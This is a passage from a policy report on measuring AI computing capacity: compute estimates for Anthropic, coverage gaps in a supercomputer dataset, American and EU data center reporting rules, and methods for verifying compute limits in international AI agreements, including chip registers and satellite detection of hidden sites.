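| Power at the two Amazon sites | 889 MW | 889 MW | 889 MW |
| Power elsewhere | 111 MW | 511 MW | 1,011 MW |
| Compute at the two sites | 670,000 H100e | 670,000 H100e | 670,000 H100e |
| Compute elsewhere | 108,000 H100e | 499,000 H100e | 988,000 H100e |
| **Total** | **0.78 million H100e** | **1.17 million H100e** | **1.66 million H100e** |

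On the central estimate, the two sites held 57% of Anthropic's compute. Epoch AI's published figure is 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million. The calculation above uses Epoch AI's figures for power and efficiency, so its agreement with the published figure isn't independent support. The agreement does show that the total depends mostly on one disputed number, the 1.4 GW.

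The doubt about Mississippi has little effect on the estimate. If Anthropic used none of that site but still had 1.4 GW in total, the missing power would have to be at other sites, mostly with more efficient chips, and the central total would rise by about 5%, to 1.23 million H100e. An analyst who only added up sites would have cut the total by 30%.

An estimate based on spending is lower. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42% of what OpenAI spent. The same fraction of OpenAI's compute would be only 730,000 H100e, barely more than the capacity of the two Amazon sites. Epoch AI suggests two plausible reasons for the low estimate. Anthropic's capacity may have arrived late in the year, so the full year's spending would understate it, and Trainium chips and TPUs may be cheaper to rent. OpenAI also had little reason to exaggerate a rival's capacity to its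 own investors, so the central figure seems a better guess than the spending-based one.

This total measures the computing capacity Anthropic used. Anthropic owned almost none of these chips, and the same H100e already appear in the ownership totals of Amazon and Google.

### When a partial list gets the order wrong

A dataset that misses most of the world's compute can still be representative if the missing compute is similar to the compute it includes. The supercomputer dataset shows how far this condition holds in practice.

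Pilz and colleagues included a system if it used AI chips on a single campus and, when it began operating, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer. They ran automated Google searches for every 12-day window from January 2019 to March 2025, which returned more than 20,000 web pages. A language model extracted about 2,500 distinct names of possible supercomputers from these pages. Two Chinese-language analysts searched separately for systems in China and Hong Kong, and Epoch AI staff rechecked more than 500 of the most important entries.

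The method depends on publicity, so it is more likely to find owners who want attention. To estimate how well their dataset covered each company, Pilz and colleagues compared it with public reports of how many H100-generation Nvidia chips the company had by the end of 2024.

| Company | Chips in the dataset | Publicly reported chips | Implied coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 149,000 | 350,000 | 43% |
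| Microsoft | 118,000 | 475,000–855,000 | 14–25% |
| Google | 8,000 | 170,000 | 5% |
| ByteDance | 8,000 | 310,000 | 3% |
| Apple | 0 | 180,000 | 0% |

The dataset shows Meta with about 25% more capacity than Microsoft. The public reports put Microsoft ahead, and even their low figure for Microsoft is well above Meta's. These reports are also rough, since the Microsoft range comes from an estimate of its share of Nvidia's revenue, but they would have to be badly wrong for Meta to have been ahead.

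Correcting for average coverage doesn't fix the ranking. Dividing Microsoft's and Meta's counts by 15% gives Microsoft 787,000 chips, which is within its reported range, but gives Meta 993,000, nearly three times its reported number, so Meta still ranks above Microsoft. Apple's count is zero, so dividing it by any coverage rate leaves it at zero.

Coverage also varies by chip type. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset includes at least a fifth of Nvidia's H100s and H200s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs, which Google had little reason to publicize. An analyst relying on the dataset would have missed most of the compute held by Google, the world's largest owner. For these reasons, Pilz and colleagues report shares only by sector and country and do not compare individual companies or chip types.

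### Which comparisons hold up

The safest result is that companies' share of computing performance grew. It roughly doubled to 80% between 2019 and 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. (The rest has mixed ownership.) Public institutions tend to announce their machines and companies often don't, so the missing data probably makes the shift look smaller than it was, rather than creating it.

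In March 2025, systems located in the United States had about 75% of the dataset's total performance in 16-bit arithmetic, and those in China had about 15%, a fivefold difference. Measured in H100e, the United States had 850,000 and China had 110,000, a nearly eightfold difference. The gap is probably wider in H100e because more of the chips in the United States gain speed from 8-bit numbers. The European Union had 50,000 H100e.

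A lead of 60 percentage points sounds too large for missing data to overturn, but it isn't. If the dataset covers 15% of the world's compute, the American lead within it amounts to only 9% of that compute, and 85% is unseen. China would be level if it had 47% of the world's compute in unseen systems and the United States had 38%. In general, a lead is safe from any possible missing data only if:

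coverage × lead within the records > 1 − coverage

No lead can pass this test when coverage is below 50%, which includes the database's central estimate of 46%.

Nevertheless, evidence from outside the dataset strongly supports the American lead. Pilz and colleagues compared their Chinese total with estimates from the market research firm IDC for each year from 2020 to 2024, and found coverage of 10% to 20% throughout, similar to their worldwide coverage. The later sales data put Chinese ownership at just over 5%, and even the highest estimate of smuggling leaves it far below the 71% owned by the five American companies. The size of the gap depends on the unit, the year, and whether the analyst counts location or ownership.

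Smaller changes in the country shares are not very reliable. China's share of the dataset doubled to about 40% by early 2022 and then fell back, but Pilz and colleagues aren't sure whether China's actual share changed this way or the pattern reflects which systems they found. The dataset has so few large machines that adding one can noticeably change a country's share.

Analysts can set a minimum for an owner's compute without assuming anything about how many of the owner's sites they have found. If the estimate for Colossus 2 is right, its owner has at least that much compute, however many other sites analysts have missed. Setting a maximum requires nearly complete coverage, which the dataset seems to have lacked for Apple, since it contained no Apple supercomputers even though the company had reportedly bought 180,000 H100s.

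## What operators and utilities must report

Outside analysts seldom find every site, but a government can order every operator or chip owner above a certain size to report. Several such rules exist or are forthcoming. Nearly all of them require information about electricity, because they are meant to help plan power grids and decide who pays for new lines and power plants. The United States also had a rule about computing capacity itself, but it lasted less than fifteen months.

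Who reports matters as much as what they are asked, because utilities, operators and chip owners know different things. A utility knows how much electricity passes through a customer's meter. An operator knows how much power and cooling its building can provide, but if it rents out the space, it may not know exactly which chips its tenants have installed. The chip owner knows which chips it has, but not always what its customers use them for.

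The Energy Information Administration (EIA) is the American government's energy statistics agency. PJM, supervised by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states. The table compares the main reporting schemes as they stood in early December 2026.

| Scheme | Threshold | Who reports | Main contents | Who sees the data | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
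| EIA pilot surveys | None; EIA approached 196 companies | Operators in three regions | Energy use, building, cooling, servers | EIA, which may publish research from them | Voluntary |
| Form EIA-872 | 1 MW of IT design capacity | About 1,400 respondents | Energy use, physical and operational characteristics | EIA; the public gets totals | Proposed |
| Revised Form EIA-861 | Depends on the new form | Utilities | Electricity sold to data centers | EIA, which publishes the current form's data by utility | Required by a law signed on December 3 |
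| PJM large-load register | 50 MW | Utilities | Large customers | PJM | Approved by FERC |
| EU data center reporting | 500 kW of installed IT power | Owners and operators | Energy, water, waste heat, server capacity | The Commission and member states; the public gets totals | In force |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁰ operations per second | Companies with large clusters | Existence, location, computing power | The Commerce Department | Rescinded |

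### The American survey

In March 2026, EIA (2026) announced pilot studies in Texas, Washington State, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, area. It asked each of 196 companies about at least one data center in its region, so the pilots could test the questions but couldn't produce a total for a company or a state.

EIA's survey collected more detail than an electricity bill shows. Its questions covered on-site power generation, annual electricity consumption, the type of data center, year of construction, floor area, power usage effectiveness, cooling and "server metrics", according to an April 9 letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren (EIA, 2026). EIA gave each location only a subset of the questions. It planned a second round in at least three more states and expected to finish both rounds by the end of September.

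On November 27, EIA proposed a permanent annual survey, Form EIA-872. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover every American data center with at least 1 MW of IT design capacity, starting in 2027. EIA expects 1,400 responses a year, taking 12,200 hours in total. Each response would take nearly nine hours and cost about $830. The public can comment until January 26, 2027.

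A threshold of 1 MW is low enough for almost any purpose in AI governance. One megawatt of IT power would support about 270 to 1,400 H100e, based on Epoch AI's estimates for sites in the United States and China. A company could hardly avoid the survey by splitting a large cluster among medium-sized buildings. The definition of a facility also includes campuses whose buildings share power and cooling, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese report that draws on the legal news site JD Supra.

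It isn't yet certain that answering will be compulsory. Voltgrid News found no statement on this in the Federal Register notice, which also doesn't list the questions. Senator Warren's office had treated the matter as decided in April, when it issued *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026). EIA was more cautious in the letter behind that headline, writing that it "currently" planned to develop a mandatory survey after evaluating the pilots.

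EIA seems to have the power to compel answers. In their letter, Senators Warren and Josh Hawley cited the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974, which, as Warren's office quotes it, lets the agency require data from facilities engaged in "major energy consumption". A compulsory survey is therefore the most likely outcome. But the White House budget office still has to approve the form, and under the Paperwork Reduction Act nobody can be penalized for ignoring a federal form that lacks the office's approval number.

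### Why the answers would stay confidential

EIA intends to publish the results only in aggregate, under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018. An agency that collects data under this law may use them only for statistical purposes. Other officials can't use a company's answers to regulate, prosecute or tax it, and an employee who willfully discloses them can go to prison.

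So even if operators had to list every chip in the building on the form, the officials responsible for AI policy couldn't look up a particular site. They would get a national total, and perhaps totals for states or types of data center. Statistical agencies usually withhold a total if one or two respondents account for most of it, since a competitor could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. This could happen often with AI, because five companies own most of the world's compute.

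Aggregate figures would still be useful. EIA acknowledges that no source comprehensively measures data centers' electricity use. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) cites an Energy Department estimate that they used about 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and could use 6.7% to 12% by 2028. A measured total would narrow that range. Analysts could also compare it with the sum of their site estimates, if they allowed for the many data centers that do ordinary computing.

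The survey's annual energy totals can hide the size of fast-growing sites. Each survey will cover the previous year, so the 2027 survey will cover 2026. If a data center with 100 MW of total facility power opened on December 1, 2026 and ran at 70% of capacity, its operator would report about 52 gigawatt-hours (GWh), the same as for a site that averaged 6 MW all year. A question about capacity at the end of the year would keep analysts from mistaking the larger site for the smaller one.

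### Returns from utilities and grid operators

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which is mainly about permits for energy and infrastructure projects, will add a second source of American data. The Senate passed the bill by 62 votes to 33 in November. The White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026) and CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law and why it's controversial* (2026) both confirm that Congress completed its passage on December 1 and the president signed it on December 3.

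Utilities would have to report electricity sold to data centers separately, according to a fact sheet Edwards cites from Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the bill's sponsors. 商傳媒 reports that EIA would have to change Form EIA-861, the annual form on which utilities already report their sales to homes, businesses and factories. The main purpose is to make data centers pay more of the cost of the grid. Heinrich's office expects them to pay about $55 billion toward transmission over ten years, about $35 billion more than under existing policy.

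The revised form could reveal more about individual sites than the survey of operators. EIA publishes Form 861 data for each utility by name. If a small rural utility serves a single data center, the utility's "data center" line would give that site's annual electricity consumption to anyone who knew the area. However, EIA may withhold such figures, and the total for a utility with dozens of data centers would reveal little about any one of them.

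A utility can report only the electricity it sells. The data center in Vineland, New Jersey, with 62 gas-powered generators, could use a great deal of energy and barely appear on Form 861. The survey of operators would measure such sites' energy use better than the form does if EIA keeps the pilots' question about on-site generation.

Grid operators need to know about large customers before they connect, so their records can be more timely. 商傳媒 reports that FERC has approved a proposal requiring utilities in PJM's territory to enter customers of 50 MW or more in a large-load register. A 2025 Texas law requires developers of new loads of at least 75 MW to disclose whether they have made a similar connection request elsewhere in the state, which helps the grid operator discount speculative projects.

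The US Energy Department wants such records to be updated after a project applies. In a filing to FERC, described in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026), the department argued that PJM should be able to track continuously whether a project enters service or is delayed, reduced or cancelled. The department was concerned about who should pay for new power plants, but the same record would also help analysts, who now infer many opening dates from photographs of roofs and chillers.

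The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, is concerned instead with data centers suddenly disconnecting. In July 2024, a power line fault in Northern Virginia caused data centers to disconnect about 1,500 MW of load almost at once. According to 商傳媒, NERC has now asked FERC to approve a standard for computing loads of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kilovolts or more. Grid engineers need to know how a site reacts to a voltage dip, which depends on its power supplies and backup batteries and has little to do with its chip model.

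For current chips, a 50 MW threshold is close to the one in the 2023 executive order. If the 50 MW is total facility power, the IT power is between 36 and 42 MW, depending on the peak PUE. At the density of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, that would support 42,000 to 49,000 H100e, just below the order's 50,500. But chips get more efficient with each generation, so the largest cluster that fits under a fixed power threshold will keep growing.

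### The European returns

The European Union has the most developed system of data center reporting. Its revised Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 covers data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power, half EIA's proposed threshold. The directive exempts those used only for defense and civil protection. A 2024 regulation set out the details. The first reports were due in September 2024, and since 2025 they have been due by May 15 each year.

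Operators report each site's name, owner, operator, location, floor area, installed IT power, total energy use and IT energy use. They also report water use, waste heat, renewable energy, refrigerants and data traffic. An analyst with these figures could skip much of the work of measuring fans, because they would already have the installed IT power and could calculate the site's ordinary PUE from its total and IT energy use.

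The public can't see the figures reported for individual sites. The directive requires member states to make operators publish information about their data centers, with an exception for trade secrets. But the 2024 regulation treats each site's data as confidential commercial information, so the Commission publishes only national and European figures.

Compliance was poor at first. The Commission's first technical report, published in 2025, covered about 770 data centers, roughly a third of the number expected to report. Averages from this sample may well be biased toward efficient, well-organized operators. A total would be too low unless adjusted for the missing sites, which may not resemble the ones that reported.

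The regulation requires operators to report computing capacity, but it uses a benchmark called SERT that tests ordinary processors, memory and storage, so the figures are little help in estimating AI capacity. A rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs could do thousands of times more AI arithmetic than a rack of ordinary servers without a comparable difference in its SERT score. The obvious remedy would be to add a line for AI chips to the report operators must already file.

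The Uptime Institute expected the European figures to finally prompt EIA to act, and advised American operators to prepare for a possible mandate in 2024. EIA didn't propose its national survey until late 2026.

### The threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that used the Defense Production Act to require companies to report when they trained very large models. Companies also had to report the existence, location and total computing power of any large computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed.

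Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, a cluster counted if its machines were in a single data center, were linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. The network condition excluded buildings full of chips that couldn't work together on one model.

In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to report quarterly, including on activities planned for the following six months. The proposal kept the 10²⁰ threshold, excluded sparsity from the calculation, and raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. The department thought no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, about one for every 90 respondents in EIA's proposed survey.

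President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, and the department never finalized the rule. Since then, no federal rule has required American companies to report the size of their clusters.

The order's threshold was about:

10²⁰ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 50,500 H100e

This assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which the order didn't specify. At that precision, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack performs 360 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 278 racks would reach the threshold. The number would be 139 for 4-bit operations and 556 for 16-bit operations. A company close to the threshold could therefore have argued plausibly either that it had to report or that it didn't.

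An analyst can convert the threshold into electrical capacity by dividing it by a site's compute per megawatt. The table shows the results for five sites, using Epoch AI's estimates.

| Site | Main chips | H100e per MW | IT power at 50,500 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Lake Mariner | Google TPU v7 | 1,395 | 36 MW |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,175 | 43 MW |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium2 | 789 | 64 MW |
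| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910C | 476 | 106 MW |
| Huawei Wuhu | Mixed, including Nvidia H20 | 269 | 188 MW |

The first building at Horinger has an estimated 42 MW of IT power, about what a cluster like Colossus 2 would need to reach the threshold. But the building has only about 19,000 H100e, well under half the reportable amount. This is slightly less than the site's average density would imply, because some of the building's chips are older 910Bs. No single power limit can replace the order's threshold. A limit of 43 MW would cover many sites with far less compute, and a limit of 106 MW would let a cluster with Colossus 2's chips and more than 120,000 H100e go unreported.

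Wuhu is an even clearer case. When Epoch AI revised the mix of chips it assumed there, its estimate of the site's compute fell from nearly twice the threshold to barely above it, but its power estimate hardly changed. Accurate energy reports from Huawei would not have revealed the need for this correction.

Reports that give only annual consumption are even harder to interpret. Suppose a site reports 350 GWh for the year, an average of 40 MW. If data centers typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, the site has 50 to 67 MW of total facility power. With a peak PUE between 1.2 and 1.4, its IT power is 36 to 56 MW. The site could have as few as 17,000 H100e if it uses the same chips as Horinger, or as many as 65,000 if it uses the same chips as Colossus 2. If it is an ordinary cloud data center, it may have hardly any H100e.

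The choice of extra information to request matters more than the amount. If the same site also reported an IT capacity of exactly 45 MW, the range would still be 21,000 to 53,000 H100e, a factor of 2.5. If it instead reported that it used the same chips as Colossus 2, the range would be 42,000 to 65,000 H100e, a factor of about 1.6, even with the IT capacity unknown. A full list of chips would make the power figures unnecessary for estimating computing capacity, though they would still help catch mistakes.

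Energy returns are better for ruling sites out. Even with the efficient chips at Lake Mariner, a cluster at the threshold would use about 230 GWh a year if it ran at 60% of capacity with a peak PUE of 1.2. A site that truthfully reports 20 GWh can't have been running such a cluster all year, though it might have one that opened in December or sits idle. The 230 GWh figure will also fall as future chips need less power.

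### A return that would measure compute

Most proposals for better reporting still focus on energy. *Information is Power* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that Congress should direct EIA to require standardized reporting of electricity use. Operators would separately report the electricity used by IT equipment, cooling and power delivery, and would divide AI work between training and inference. ARI points out that estimates of the energy used by one chatbot query range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours, depending on the method.

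The first part of this proposal would remove the guesswork about PUE. That would be useful, but the difference between a peak PUE of 1.2 and 1.4 changes an estimate of compute by only 17%. The split between training and inference would interest policymakers, but many chips can switch from one to the other within a day, so an annual average wouldn't show how much training the owner could do.

A few extra fields would make an energy return much more informative about compute:

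- **AI chips by model**, with the number installed and in operation on a fixed date
- **The chip owner**, including its parent company
- **Any user that rents a large share of the chips**, such as a fifth or more
- **The largest group of chips on one fast network**
- **IT power capacity on the same date**, with the capacity due to open in the next year

The most important field is the chip count for each model. A regulator can use it to calculate H100e from published specifications, or to calculate 4-bit speed or memory bandwidth if those become better measures. This makes the field more robust than the order's question about total computing power. The form would have to specify whether a GB200 superchip counts as one AI chip or two.

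In early 2024, EIA began a similar emergency survey of cryptocurrency miners. According to the Uptime Institute, it covered facility information, energy consumption and demand, and a count of installed equipment, so EIA has already considered it reasonable to ask for counts of specialized machines. Miners sued because EIA had skipped the usual comment period, and the agency stopped the survey within weeks and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. Form EIA-872 is going through the ordinary process, which is slower but gives opponents fewer grounds for a legal challenge.

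One form probably can't cover all five fields, because no single company knows all the answers. At Stargate Abilene, for example, Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI would each know only some of them. It would be better for the facility operator to report power and the chip owner to report chips and large users, both under the same site number. The authority could then compare the two reports. If the operator reported 100 MW and the chip owner reported 10,000 GB200-generation GPUs, which need about 21 MW, one of them would have to explain the difference.

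The threshold for reporting chips should probably apply to an owner's total rather than to each cluster. Under the 2023 order, a company with ten separate clusters of 40,000 H100e could have had 400,000 H100e without reporting any of them. An ownership rule could also include chips that domestic companies keep abroad, which a survey of domestic buildings misses. It still wouldn't cover foreign companies' chips in foreign buildings, and an authority would have to check by other means whether owners had reported honestly.

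### Objections to disclosure

Companies object that chip counts are trade secrets. A rival that knew how many chips of each type a company had could indeed infer something about its costs, its suppliers and when it might release a larger model. But large companies already disclose some of this information when it benefits them. SpaceX described its clusters in its share prospectus, and Oracle told investors how much power it had at six buildings in Abilene. SemiAnalysis sells estimates for many other sites. Competitors may therefore learn less from a report than companies suggest, though tenants' names and plans for future sites are often still secret.

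A regulator could see the figures immediately and publish them later, or publish only totals. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so for a company that grew at the same rate, a figure published a year late would equal about a third of its current capacity. It would be of little use to a competitor, but researchers could still use it to check their old estimates and correct their methods.

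Site security is a more serious concern. A database that combined every site's chips, users and power supply would be much more useful to a spy or saboteur than scattered permit files, even though the addresses of most large data centers are already public. The authority can reduce the risk by not collecting floor plans, network diagrams or details of electrical feeds, none of which it needs to estimate compute. Some risk would remain, because a list of who has the most chips and where would still be worth stealing.

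The burden of reporting seems small for companies of this size. EIA puts the cost of its whole survey at $1.16 million a year, about the price of one commercial satellite image a month of each of the 96 sites in Epoch AI's database, and the survey would cover far more sites. Chip owners already keep inventories for their accounts and insurance. Reporting would be a greater burden for a university or small cloud company with a few hundred chips, which is a good reason to exempt small owners from the chip questions.

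A more serious complaint is that a government might collect data for statistics and then use them for enforcement. If operators suspected this, they might answer late, vaguely or falsely, which would make EIA's energy statistics worse. The 2018 law rightly forbids such use, so it would be a mistake to add chip fields to Form EIA-872 and later open the answers to regulators. A regulator that needs figures for individual sites should collect them under a separate law that makes the regulatory purpose clear from the start. The Defense Production Act served that role in 2023 and also protects confidential business information, but a new president can end a scheme that depends on an executive order.

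EIA could still publish a national count of AI chips by chip generation without naming their owners, provided no single owner dominated the figures. Analysts now have to guess how many of the chips sold are running. An official count for the United States, which has most of the known capacity, would reduce that uncertainty more than finding another dozen data centers would.

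## Checking declared capacity and searching for undeclared sites

A government that requires companies to report their chips still has to check whether the reports are true. States that agreed to limit AI would find this harder, because they could not search each other's buildings at will. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists the size and speed of computing resources among the claims that states may want to verify. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) covers unauthorized AI development and unauthorized data centers, such as those that exceed an agreed limit on computing capacity. Facility records mainly help with the data centers.

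### How accurate an estimate has to be

A government can tolerate large errors when it assesses whether export controls are keeping a rival behind. Epoch AI estimates that in late November 2026, Colossus 2 had nearly 14 times as much compute as Huawei's Horinger site. If Epoch AI had overestimated Colossus 2 by a factor of 1.4, its usual margin for IT power, and underestimated Horinger by the same factor, Colossus 2 would still have seven times as much compute. Errors of this size wouldn't reverse the ranking of the United States and China either.

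The same estimates are much weaker evidence about whether restricted chips have reached a particular site, as Epoch AI's revision of the chip mix at Wuhu showed. An official looking for smuggled chips needs shipping records, informants or a look inside the building.

Checking a limit on the size of a site requires more precision. Suppose an agreement caps IT power at 100 MW per site, and an analyst estimates from the cooling equipment that one site has 110 MW. The 80% range would be 79 to 154 MW, so the site could easily be under the cap. If overestimates and underestimates are equally likely, the estimate would have to be at least 140 MW for the analyst to be 90% confident of a violation, and at most 71 MW for the same confidence that the site complies.

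Confirming a cap to within 10% is even harder. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a site 10% over the cap would appear to be over it about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a site exactly at the cap, so the estimate would barely distinguish the two.

A national cap is somewhat easier to check, because errors at different sites partly cancel out. With about 13 sites of equal size and unrelated errors, the 80% range for the total would shrink to roughly 10% either way. In practice the errors are often related, because companies such as Google reuse their building designs.

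Some proposed limits are also very low. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Three of these set a threshold for the speed or size of a cluster: Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, and Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (all 2025). The table converts their thresholds to H100e, assuming 8-bit arithmetic, and to IT power at the density of Colossus 2.

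| Proposal | Rule above the threshold | Threshold | H100e | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Ban | 10²⁰ operations per second | 50,500 | 43 MW |
| Miotti and colleagues | Ban | 10¹⁹ operations per second | 5,050 | 4.3 MW |
| Aguirre | License | 10¹⁸ operations per second | 505 | 430 kW |
| Miotti and colleagues | License | 10¹⁷ operations per second | 51 | 43 kW |
| Scher and colleagues | Monitoring | 16 H100s | 16 | 14 kW |

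An outside analyst could probably find a site at the top of this table and roughly estimate its size. At the bottom, the agreement would apply to a couple of servers, which could fit in an ordinary office.

### Testing a declaration

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into checking declared uses of compute and searching for undeclared ones. An undeclared use could happen at a known data center or at one the other side doesn't know about. Their six main methods are security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. They treat satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements.

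Suppose a state declares a site with 100,000 GB200-generation chips, or about 253,000 H100e. At Epoch AI's figure of about 2,090 W per chip, the site needs 209 MW of IT power.

**Images.** The visible cooling equipment should support roughly that much power. With an error factor of 1.4, any estimate between 149 and 292 MW would be consistent with the declaration. An estimate of 80 MW would suggest that many of the chips were somewhere else or hadn't arrived. An estimate of 450 MW would mean the site had room for about twice as many chips as the state had declared, though it might be planning to expand.

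**Electricity.** At a peak PUE between 1.2 and 1.4, the site would have 251 to 292 MW of total facility power. At the usual 60–80% of capacity, its meter should show an average of about 150 to 234 MW. If the site had 20% more chips than declared, the expected range would be 180 to 281 MW. These ranges overlap so much that a meter reading often couldn't show whether the declaration was true.

**Chip deliveries.** The inspecting state adds up the chips at all the declared sites and compares the total with chipmakers' delivery records, allowing a quarter or two for installation. This is feasible for new chips because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory the chips need, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Existing chips are harder to account for because nobody kept a central register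 of the millions already sold.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech procedure that requires no new technology. Each state reports its AI data centers, counts the chips in them and keeps a register of the chips' owners and locations. Inspectors then visit the sites and check that a random sample of the registered chips is there. Between visits, cameras and perimeter controls can show whether anyone has removed chips. States already accept similar monitoring under nuclear treaties.

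The sample can be surprisingly small. If a fraction *f* of the registered chips is missing, a random sample of *n* chips will include at least one missing chip with a probability of about:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 10% of a site's declared chips are missing, checking 29 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If 1% are missing, it takes about 300 checks for the same chance, even at a site with 100,000 chips. The register would have to record repairs, or inspectors would count chips being repaired as missing.

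Checking a sample from the register only shows whether the declared chips are present. To find extra chips, inspectors also have to pick racks at random, read the serial numbers and look them up in the register. They need access to every hall, including those that supposedly contain only ordinary servers. But a physical count can confirm a cap to within 10%, which isn't possible with estimates from cooling equipment or electricity bills.

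The difficulty is more political than technical. A large data center may hold trade secrets or run a government's classified networks, and its owner won't want foreign inspectors reading labels there. Moving AI chips into a small number of designated sites would leave fewer buildings to inspect, and Scher and Thiergart point out that the chips could keep their existing owners. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself. Without such a rule, a state could block an inspection, and the other states would have only their satellite images to rely on.

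Chips could eventually report their own locations, for example by measuring how long signals take to reach servers in known places. Scher and Thiergart expected secure versions to take at least two years to develop. Baker and colleagues judge that states could probably circumvent most of the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) instead proposes equipment that states could quickly add to existing data centers.

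### How small a site a search can find

Inspectors can only visit sites they know about. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten examined how the size of an unknown site affects the chances of finding it. They concluded that detection would fail before other parts of an agreement, such as tracking new chips or monitoring known ones. The table summarizes their findings for sites whose owners don't try to hide them. The power figure for the largest size is based on their ratio of about 1 kW per H100e.

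| Site | Power | Typical cooling | How unusual it looks | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | Very large outdoor plant | Very unusual | Mostly feasible |
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual for a building of its size | Mostly feasible |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket | Much harder |
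| 100 H100e | 100 kW | Small air-conditioning units | Fits in a 12-meter container | Infeasible |

Large sites are easier to detect because of the equipment they need to remove heat. Cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW, and a site with 10,000 H100e could fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. A 1 MW site can use the same chillers as many other businesses, and a 100 kW site needs only packaged air conditioning, which 43% of American commercial buildings have.

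Electricity records also get less useful as sites get smaller. A utility will notice a customer that draws 10 MW day and night, but that customer may be a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, some as large as 500 MW. At 100 kW, an AI site could be one of millions of mid-size commercial customers.

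These sizes depend on the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten used the power rating of an H100 server, but 10 MW of IT power would support about 14,000 H100e at the density of Lake Mariner's TPUs and only 4,800 at Horinger's density. The cooling clue is also less reliable than the table may suggest, because some of the largest AI sites, including Abilene, use air-cooled chillers. The number of chillers would still reveal a site like Abilene.

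The 10 MW limit comes largely from one test. Koopmanschap and Barten report results for Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program for recognizing data centers in satellite images. The program identified every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). One of the smallest was a university cluster.

Four misses are too few to establish where detection fails. A program that recognized half of all small sites would still miss four out of four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't give the number of larger sites in the sample, so the perfect score is hard to interpret. Ten successes out of ten, for example, would be compatible with a true detection rate of 74%. None of the four misses was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might work somewhat below 10 MW.

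Koopmanschap and Barten write that a single open study can show that detection is possible at 10,000 H100e, but doesn't establish the smallest site anyone could find. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones. The search would be harder if an owner deliberately hid a site. In that case, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they consider a site at the upper end difficult to hide.

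Whether finding sites above 10,000 H100e is enough depends on what a violator could do with a smaller one. Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification should make violations much harder, for instance by making a prohibited training run take over 100 times as long. Suppose the run would normally need 100,000 H100e for three months. At one hidden site of 10,000 H100e, it would take two and a half years, only ten times as long. At a site of 1,000 H100e, it would take 25 years, or 100 times as long. To meet that standard, a search would have to find sites as small as about 1,000 H100e, which images currently seem to miss.

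The violator may also have several hidden sites. Developers are getting better at training one model across distant data centers, so 20 sites with 5,000 chips each might replace one with 100,000. Scher and Thiergart estimate that each site would draw about 6 MW, about as much as 5,500 American homes. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory and using searches for secret data centers as a backup, although they think searches might work if they only needed to find sites with more than 50,000 chips.

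Better algorithms add to the problem by reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 H100e today would need 10,000 in just over two years. A search that was adequate when states signed an agreement could therefore stop being so before the agreement's first review.

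### Why a search produces candidates

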